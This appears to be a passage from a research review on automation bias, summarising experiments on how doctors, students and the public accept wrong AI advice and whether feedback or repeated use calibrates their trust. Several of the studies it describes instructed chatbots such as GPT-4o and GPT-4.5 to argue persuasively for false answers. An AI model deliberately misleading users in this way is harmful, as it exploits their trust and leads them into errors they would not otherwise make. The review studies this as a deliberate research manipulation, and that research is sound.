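Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. These gaps overstate the damage from wrong advice because they also include whatever help the right suggestions gave.

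AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, that included the missing comparison. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. But readers weren't simply copying the tool, because they correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy patients it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21 percent when reading alone. Having the tool may have made them stricter about what counted as suspicious, which would reduce both detections and false alarms. Eye-tracking gave the attention theory only modest support. On the cancers the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the tool and 0.47 without it.

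Experience sometimes helps more than it did in the 2023 experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

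For language models, the clearest test with planted errors is a 2025 randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

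That average covers all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, it was about 28 points on each. Doctors could also choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70 percent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course evidently didn't fully protect them from flawed advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

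In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a dermatology assistant that looks up and cites medical sources, and let it make its own mistakes rather than planting errors. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Out of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician switched in 17 of these, or 35 percent. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched 64 percent of the time.

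Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases. In a later trial on managing patients, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did no better than the model alone.

### Assistants that are wrong on purpose

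In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 members of the public answered hard questions. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because they wanted questions on which a language model would confidently make things up. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

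Participants got six questions and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask the AI, and in the fifth experiment its answer appeared whether they asked or not. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for saying "I don't know." The table shows percentages of all questions, first without AI and then with it.

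| Experiment | "I don't know", unpaid | "I don't know", paid | Correct, unpaid | Correct, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36 → 6 | | | |
| 1b (310 people) | 44 → 3 | | | |
| 2 (812 people) | 17 → 1 | 21 → 2 | 28 → 10 | 33 → 17 |
| 3 (843 people) | 32 → 2 | 41 → 8 | 28 → 11 | 27 → 16 |
| 4 (853 people, advice always shown) | 35 → 1 | 39 → 7 | 27 → 7 | 27 → 14 |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every version. Payment helped somewhat, as people who stood to lose money asked the AI less often (in experiment 2, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and got more answers right. They still did much worse than people without AI. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no sign of this. Payment had only a small effect on these answers with or without AI.

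Under the payment rule, at the average rates in experiment 2, a paid participant with AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, and one without AI would lose about 8 cents. Both would have done better to decline every question.

The drop in "I don't know" answers could still reflect sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't, because the advice was wrong, but the participants didn't know that. People who have found chatbots right about most trivia have a reason to answer when a chatbot offers an answer. When the researchers tried newer models such as GPT-5.5, these were often right on all but the hardest question. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. People without AI got about 28 percent right, so some of those with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

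Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, made the AI wrong only half the time. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that tempt people towards a particular wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Each puzzle came with an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to argue either for the right answer or for the tempting wrong one.

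In the first experiment (359 people), people who had the assistant opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

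Some reports of the 80 percent figure omit that it covers only the puzzles where people opened the chat. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026), for example, reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time. But people opened the chat on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it would have misled them, so they followed its wrong advice on about 42 percent. Many of them would also have fallen for the same tempting answer without the AI. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better estimate of the AI's influence. If the assistant had no effect on puzzles where people left it closed, the fall was about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it, which is still a large effect but about a third of the reported 80 percent.

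Time pressure did only some of the harm we would expect from the attention theory. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy with and without AI but did not reliably change how selectively people followed the advice. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been correct. These participants rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones.

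We can express these results using signal detection theory, where d' measures how well people tell right advice from wrong and a negative c means they readily accept advice.

| Experiment | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | +0.63 |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
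| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 0.62 | -1.14 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, control | 88% | 80% | 0.31 | -1.00 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, pay and feedback | 92% | 58% | 1.22 | -0.81 |

The share of wrong advice that people follow ranges from 20 to 80 percent, probably largely because the studies were designed differently. The first two rows count only cases where a person had already given a different answer. Shaw and Nave's participants gave no answer first and presumably opened the chat when they were stuck. Bo and colleagues asked for a first answer because they thought online participants have little reason to engage when advice appears alongside the question, which can make over-reliance look artificially high. A bookkeeper resembles the people in the first two rows when she checks her own calculation against the assistant, and is closer to those in the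 other three when she asks about something she has never looked up.

### From susceptibility to harm

An experiment in which the AI is always wrong measures how susceptible people are to bad advice, but not how much harm a real product does, because that also depends on how often the product is wrong and how often its users would have been right without it.

The average effect of access to an assistant depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the assistant's answers were right and lowered accuracy by 14.3 points when they were wrong. If people behaved the same way at every error rate, access would raise average accuracy as long as the assistant was right more than about 36 percent of the time. If it was right 95 percent of the time, the average gain would be about 23 points, even though people would still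 follow most of the wrong answers they consulted.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with help from an AI that was usually right. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of those readings. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, which is 10 percent of the AI's errors and 0.2 percent of all readings.

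How readily people accept a wrong answer probably depends on how often they see one. Someone who gets a wrong answer to every second question may become suspicious, while someone who gets one a month may stop checking. Experiments full of planted errors could therefore understate how often people would accept a rare one. They could also overstate it, because experimenters choose errors that are hard to spot. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right, and that case matters most for a commercial assistant.

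### Confidence in assisted answers

In experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants without AI averaged 29.6 and got 28 percent right, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Unpaid participants with AI averaged 75.9 but got 10 percent right, a gap of 66 points. Payment narrowed this gap only to about 56 points. The question didn't ask for a probability, so these figures are rough, but the gaps with AI are far too large to be an artefact of the scale.

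In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where half the advice was right, people's confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 20 percentage points without AI and about 26 with it. In their third experiment, people with the assistant averaged 82.2 percent confidence, which did not differ significantly between puzzles where the assistant was right and puzzles where it was wrong. Their accuracy was 74.4 percent when it was right and 37.7 percent when it was wrong, so they were overconfident by about 8 points with good advice and about 44 with bad advice.

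Some of this overconfidence does not come from AI. When Jones and colleagues tried out hard two-option questions for their experiments on repeated use, people's confidence averaged 64.3 percent, but they answered only 47 percent of the questions correctly. Any study of confidence therefore needs a comparison group that works without AI.

Steyvers and colleagues studied people's confidence in a model's answers rather than in their own. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and this probability tracks accuracy fairly well, but users normally see only the text. In an illustration from the paper, the model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads its explanation puts the chance that it is right at 0.95. The researchers call the difference in reliability between the model's confidence and the reader's the calibration gap. They also describe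 a discrimination gap, meaning that the model's probabilities separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than readers can. At least some of the information users need is therefore in the model's probabilities but missing from its text.

Help from an assistant also makes it harder for people to judge their own work. Koch's explanation is that people normally judge their ability partly by what they produce. A novice's essay usually shows inexperience, but with an assistant the novice can produce something that looks expert. This would explain why people overrated their AI-assisted scores on law-school admission problems. Programmers make a related mistake about their own speed.

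People who overrate what they did with an assistant may still know fairly well what they can do without one. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants rated their confidence in their answers on an unaided final test. The researchers calculated how often a person's right answers got higher confidence than their wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.75 for people who had practised without AI and 0.70 for those who had practised with it, and the differences across the five groups were not significant.

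### What changes acceptance

When a model's explanations don't convey its uncertainty, the obvious remedy is to state it. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations to open with words expressing low, medium or high confidence. People's estimates rose and fell with the confidence expressed, and when it matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. Longer explanations also raise people's confidence, so making an assistant's answers longer could undo some of the benefit.

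This remedy works only if the stated confidence is accurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each of the AI's recommendations had a label showing high, moderate or low confidence. The label fitted on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one, and was backwards on seven. People answered alone first, and then seeing the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 20 points where the label fitted and by 2 points where it was backwards.

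Much of the harm from the backwards labels came from under-reliance, or rejecting right advice. Fregosi and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio, where 1 means that people who started out wrong rejected right advice as often as they accepted it. The ratio was 0.54 with fitting labels and 6.29 with backwards ones, so people rejected most of the right advice that was labelled doubtful. The corresponding ratio for following wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46. Over the whole session, the high and low labels were right eight times and wrong seven, so they were nearly worthless, but people kept responding to them.

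Explanations and sources can also fail to protect people from wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each of CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to its answer in 76.9 percent of cases where they saw support and 34 percent where they saw none. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in only 34.8 percent of cases where they saw support, compared with 92 percent where they saw none. The 34.8 percent figure represents 8 of 23 cases, and the citations weren't randomly assigned, so physicians who were already persuaded may have judged the sources more kindly. Still, checking the sources was a careful step, and it didn't protect physicians from these errors. *AI Consilium* cites a randomized study with a similar result, in which biased AI recommendations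 made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A second opinion may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal gave these doctors new information about which recommendations were bad, so their own judgment may not have improved. The overall score also doesn't show whether they rejected some good advice.

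Other interventions try to make people think harder. Bo and colleagues found that leaving out the model's final answer helped people resist wrong advice but made them significantly slower. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried intervening only when a user's trust was unusually high or low. Their participants, who included practising doctors, worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each one. Doctors accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

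Srinivasan and Thomason showed participants arguments for the AI's answer when their trust was low and arguments against it when their trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance, which makes sense because a delay gives a sceptic no new reason to accept the advice. The method depended on asking people about their trust after every problem, and the researchers could not accurately predict trust from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas people using an assistant at work often do not.

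## Does repeated use teach people when to trust an assistant?

Someone who uses an assistant for months sees far more of its answers than a participant in a single experiment. After being misled a few times, a bookkeeper might learn which kinds of question the assistant gets wrong and become more careful with those. Or she might grow complacent. Because most answers are fine, or seem to be, she might check fewer of them each month and become more confident without having learned much.

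Which of these happens seems to depend a good deal on whether the user gets ground-truth feedback, that is, finds out afterwards whether an answer was right. Jones and colleagues tested this by controlling both how often an assistant was right and whether people learned the correct answers.

### Five conversations with a good or a bad adviser

In the first experiment, 123 American students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions by text with an adviser. The adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, true or false. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record: it was right all four times for some students, twice for others, and never for the rest. In the fifth conversation,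 the adviser disagreed with the student's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched.

The students saw the correct answer after every conversation. By the fifth conversation, 95 percent switched if their adviser had a perfect record, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers, and the figures were 90, 88 and 89 percent. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times running was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

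In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about, which made switching easy. Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, made switching harder by using the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who got feedback. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer after a conversation.

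| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, the 46-point difference between the always-right and always-wrong advisers is larger than chance would explain. Without feedback, the always-wrong adviser did slightly better, but that difference is within chance.

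Every figure in the table is a rate of accepting a wrong answer, so 67 percent is a bad result. The students who got feedback had learned, correctly, that their adviser had a perfect record, and two thirds of them then accepted its wrong answer over something they had been nearly certain of. Only 38 percent of students without feedback accepted the same adviser's wrong answer. With about 50 people in each group, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

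The participants were probably not wrong to give in. The feedback had just shown each of them that two answers they had given with high confidence were mistaken, while the adviser had been right every time. On track record alone, it made more sense to trust the adviser. The experiment was designed to make that trust lead to a wrong answer, but with an assistant that really was right nearly always, the same habit would usually lead to the right one. Still, learning that an assistant is reliable makes a person more vulnerable to the errors it does make.

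Some students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. Far fewer of them switched, but the track record mattered in a similar way. With feedback, 25 percent followed the message if it had always been right before and 6 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. So people don't seem to need rapport with an adviser to learn how reliable it is.

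### Knowing the adviser and judging the answer

Feedback in these experiments taught people how often the assistant was right, but there is little sign that it taught them which answers to accept. On the last question of the first experiment, students switched to 82 percent of the assistant's false answers and 76 percent of its true ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The conversations also made students much more confident without making them more accurate. Before the last conversation of the first experiment, 51 percent of students had the right answer, and afterwards 47 percent did. Their average confidence in that answer rose from 21 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rise was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked questions on which each student's confidence was unusually low. But a company should worry about a 55-point rise in confidence with no gain in accuracy.

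People could resist a false argument when they already knew something about the subject. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when someone was 50 percent confident in her original answer, a true argument was only about 1 percentage point more likely to persuade her than a false one. At 90 percent confidence, the difference was about 17 points, and almost all of it came from people whose original answer was right and who were hard to persuade otherwise. But people mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of, and confidence was a poor guide on these questions. People were wrong on 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence.

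Shaw and Nave's experiment gives some reason to be more hopeful, since people who received payment and feedback became much better at telling right advice from wrong. But the experiment combined payment with feedback, so we can't say how much the feedback contributed. Its puzzles also shared a trick, so feedback on one puzzle could put people on guard for the next. Feedback may help a bookkeeper less if the questions they ask have less in common.

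### Why people learned so little without feedback

The students who never saw the correct answers could still tell the advisers apart somewhat. In the second experiment, they rated how often their adviser had said something wrong, from 1 to 7, and gave the perfect adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong adviser 4.0. The difference is real but small, given that one adviser had never argued for a wrong answer and the other always had. Students who got feedback gave ratings of 3.0 and 5.6. During the first four conversations, the students without feedback also gave in less often to the adviser that argued for wrong answers.

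None of this affected what they did in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even students who got feedback only partly acted on it. Among those whose adviser was always wrong, 61 percent took its advice in the fifth conversation, although the group afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

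Earlier experiments with human advisers were more encouraging. Jones and colleagues cite 2021 work by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without ever seeing the correct answers, by noticing who confidently agreed with them. This is a sensible method for anyone whose own confident answers are mostly right. If the bookkeeper knows sales tax well and the assistant agrees with her on twenty questions about it, she has learned something about the assistant even if nobody marks the answers.

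The design of the new experiments made this method useless. Each student had been right about two of the first four questions and wrong about the other two, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. Students could identify the bad adviser only by the quality of its arguments, and a language model can argue well for a false answer. This was a fair way to isolate the effect of conversation, but the results can't show that an expert would learn nothing from using an assistant in her own field. They apply better to the bookkeeper's treaty question, where she has no knowledge of her own to compare with the answer.

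### Feedback in ordinary use

Jones and colleagues give several reasons to think people seldom find out whether an assistant was right. People ask about what they don't know, so mistakes are hard for them to spot. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's edits. Some questions, such as whether to forgive a brother, never get a definite answer.

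The feedback that does arrive can also mislead users if they hear only about errors that cause trouble and assume the other answers were right. Suppose the assistant is right on 80 percent of the bookkeeper's sales-tax questions, and she learns of an error only when a client complains or the tax office writes. If a quarter of the errors come to light, she will hear of 5 in every 100 answers and may conclude that the assistant is right 95 percent of the time. More experience won't correct this. After 1,000 answers she will have heard of about 50 errors, and she will be more certain of the 95 percent figure.

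She gets even less feedback on the answers she rejects. If she distrusts a correct answer and does something else, she may never learn that it was right, so unjustified distrust can last as long as unjustified trust. She can get feedback by checking answers herself, but she will check less as she comes to trust the assistant, which gives her fewer chances to notice if it gets worse.

Even perfect feedback works slowly when errors are rare. The students had to tell an adviser that was always right from one that was always wrong, which takes only a few corrected answers. The bookkeeper may need to tell an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time from one that is right 98 percent of the time. If she checks 50 answers from the weaker assistant, she has a 28 percent chance of finding at most one error, about as many as she would expect from the better one.

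### Trust that starts high

People can trust an AI adviser before it has any record, then adjust that trust as they see how often it is right. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online, assigned them either GPT-5 or another participant as an adviser, and gave everyone feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50 percent. By the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90 percent if it had always been right and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent.

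Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained", though they measured what this report calls reliance. Their evidence that it isn't gained is weaker than their evidence that it starts high. The advisers argued for the truth in most of the first conversations but in only half of the last ones, which made the last ones harder to win. When the researchers compared conversations in which true and false positions were equally likely, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74 to 90 percent, although the increase was less certain with a different baseline. The high starting point matters because if a person begins by accepting most of what an assistant tells her and then receives no feedback, nothing leads her to rely on it less.

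All of this happened within single sessions. In the first experiment, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, participants earned nothing for being right, and the advisers deliberately misled them. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, hundreds of conversations over months or years might have quite different effects.

### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed people for longer but had no correct answer to compare them with. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. One chatbot had access to the earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand, and the third had no information about the person.

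In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent, more useful and closer to them over time. Perceived competence rose by 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point from the first day to the last. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these trends. People's reported willingness to take the chatbot's advice also rose, by 0.08 points per session. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change.

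It is hard to say whether people were right to think better of the chatbot. Five days is too short to find out whether advice about a strained friendship was any good, and the study did not check. Everybody talked to a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group to show whether the ratings would have risen simply because people were answering the same questions for the fifth time. The analysis also left out about a tenth of participants, who dropped out and may have liked the chatbot less.

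The study tested people's over-reliance once, after the last conversation. They listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Akbulut and colleagues counted how many impossible suggestions each person copied. On average, people who had used the chatbot with a memory copied 0.12 more than those who had used the version without personal information, and people whose chatbot had a profile copied 0.17 more. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the margins of error make a true difference of much more than half a suggestion unlikely.

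Personalisation did not noticeably increase over-reliance on this task. We can't tell whether five days of use did, because nobody took the test on the first day. The memory group copied about half a suggestion more from the plausible list, but this finding was exploratory and not corrected for the number of statistical tests.

The task also has some problems as a measure of over-reliance. The researchers told people that they would earn 10 cents for each valid use, up to 20, and another $2 if all 20 were valid. (In the end everyone got the full bonus.) A bad suggestion cost nothing except a chance at the $2, so anyone who doubted they could find 20 valid uses had a reason to paste in everything. That made the sensible acceptance threshold very low. Some of the "impossible" uses are also possible, including picking a lock and replacing a compass needle (a straightened steel paperclip will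 point north once magnetised).

After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation said they felt less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If people act on this feeling, they will hear fewer second opinions, which are one of the few ways to discover that an assistant's advice was poor.

### Months of ordinary use

Studies that last for months mostly measure self-reported attitudes and habits, and their results differ on the direction of change. According to a summary of an article on the podcast network WRKdefined, more than 1,000 Americans who answered six surveys over ten months became less willing to hand tasks to AI and to tell it things about themselves. The decline was largest for personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

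The description matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen. According to IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, the project examines how trust, self-confidence and willingness to delegate develop together. Henestrosa (2025) reports in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* that the surveys ran from September 2024 to July 2025, with 1,007 respondents in the first and 514 in the last. About half had dropped out, so it matters whether the reported decline was measured in the same people throughout or by comparing the full group with those who remained.

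The summary interprets the decline as "a calibration process". The evidence doesn't establish this, because willingness to delegate doesn't measure how often the assistants were right. Assistants improved a great deal between September 2024 and July 2025. People who became less willing to use them may have been correcting for trusting them too much at first, or moving towards under-reliance. People may also prefer to write their own condolence letters, however good the assistant is.

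*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a change that seems to go the other way. Over more than a year, 114 people's ratings of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.33 and then to 6.87. Their scores on the over-reliance part of the scale also rose, while their positive and negative attitudes towards AI both weakened. Because these are self-ratings, someone might report more over-reliance because she had become better at noticing it. But if the ratings are roughly right, people did come to rely on AI more.

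A smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), surveyed people three times over six months and found that they came to see AI as more reliable. It too describes its participants as calibrating their trust. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so the later averages must include people who weren't in the first survey, and a few newcomers could account for much of the change.

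Testing what people can do after weeks of help would be more informative. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who discussed news stories with a fact-checking chatbot over four weeks. The conversations made people believe less misinformation, but did not leave them with a lasting ability to tell true stories from false ones. The researchers also classed 14 participants, about a fifth, as having drifted from making an effort themselves to accepting the AI's guidance. One said in the first week that they were improving at the task, but by the fourth described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot did the checking. The chatbot gave these people good information about each story, and they could benefit from every answer without getting any practice at judging the answers themselves.

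Of the studies in the table, only the experiments by Jones and colleagues compared people's reliance with how often the assistant had been right, and they were also the shortest.

| Study | Duration | Feedback on what was right | What the researchers measured | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, with feedback | One session, five conversations | After every conversation | Switching to the adviser's answer | Reliance moved towards the adviser's record |
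| Jones and colleagues, without feedback | One session, five conversations | None | Switching to the adviser's answer | No adjustment to the adviser's record |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | None | Ratings of the chatbot and willingness to take its advice | Up |
| *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* | Four weeks | The chatbot's own fact-checks | Belief in misinformation and ability to tell true from false | Belief down, no lasting gain in ability |
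| *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* | Six months | Whatever daily life supplied | Perceived reliability of AI | Up |
| US panel summarised by WRKdefined | Ten months | Whatever daily life supplied | Willingness to delegate and disclose | Down, but fairly stable for professional writing |
| *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* | Over a year | Whatever daily life supplied | Self-rated dependence and attitudes | Dependence up, attitudes weaker |

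## What have school and university deployments shown?

People who use an assistant at work seldom find out how well they would have done without it, but students can find out when they take exams without one. Because exams have known answers, researchers can compare what students achieve with help, what they achieve alone afterwards, and what they believe they have learned.

The comparison works only if students tested without AI really don't use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes data from an online learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones, so anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were improving. Other things also changed in those years,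 so the data can't show that AI caused the fall in supervised scores.

Most classroom trials have measured only learning, and few have collected students' estimates of their own scores. A low exam score alone isn't evidence of poor calibration, because the student may have expected it.

### A trial in Turkish classrooms

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students had four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers.

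KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more practice problems than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. On a later test that everyone took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the group that had practiced without AI, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as that group.

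A company that tracked only success at practice would have rated both versions highly, although one did harm and the other had no measurable benefit. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch" while practising. According to *Designing Against Deskilling*, students who practised with unrestricted AI did not recognise that their performance had declined.

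### Ten minutes of help

Some harm can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had had access to AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, compared with 74 percent solved and 11 percent skipped among the others.

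That difference is probably too large. The researchers tried to exclude people who couldn't do fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone could pass with AI. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by screening people with an unaided test at the start. Among the 585 who remained, the group that had been given AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, and the other group solved 77 percent. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10 percent against 7), but that could be chance. In the third experiment, 168 people answered reading comprehension questions. Working alone afterwards, the group that had been given AI answered 76 percent correctly and skipped 8 percent, while the other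 group answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

Part of this effect may reflect mood more than ability. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and people who have just lost a tool that did the work may not feel like doing the last three sums by hand. The test also came immediately, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work alone don't learn what they are capable of. That would be a failure of calibration, but their experiments measured only performance and persistence.

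### A gain from ordinary ChatGPT

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot could help. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about the topic. Some could use any AI tool, including a ChatGPT account already open on the screen, and the rest could use only the web and the library. Everyone then took a test without aids, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without aids.

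Students without AI got 56.3 percent of the first test right, and access to AI added 6.7 percentage points. A week later the gain was 5.1 percentage points. Each gain equals 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes put the loss with GPT Base in Turkey at 0.19 standard deviations. They also pooled randomized experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations.

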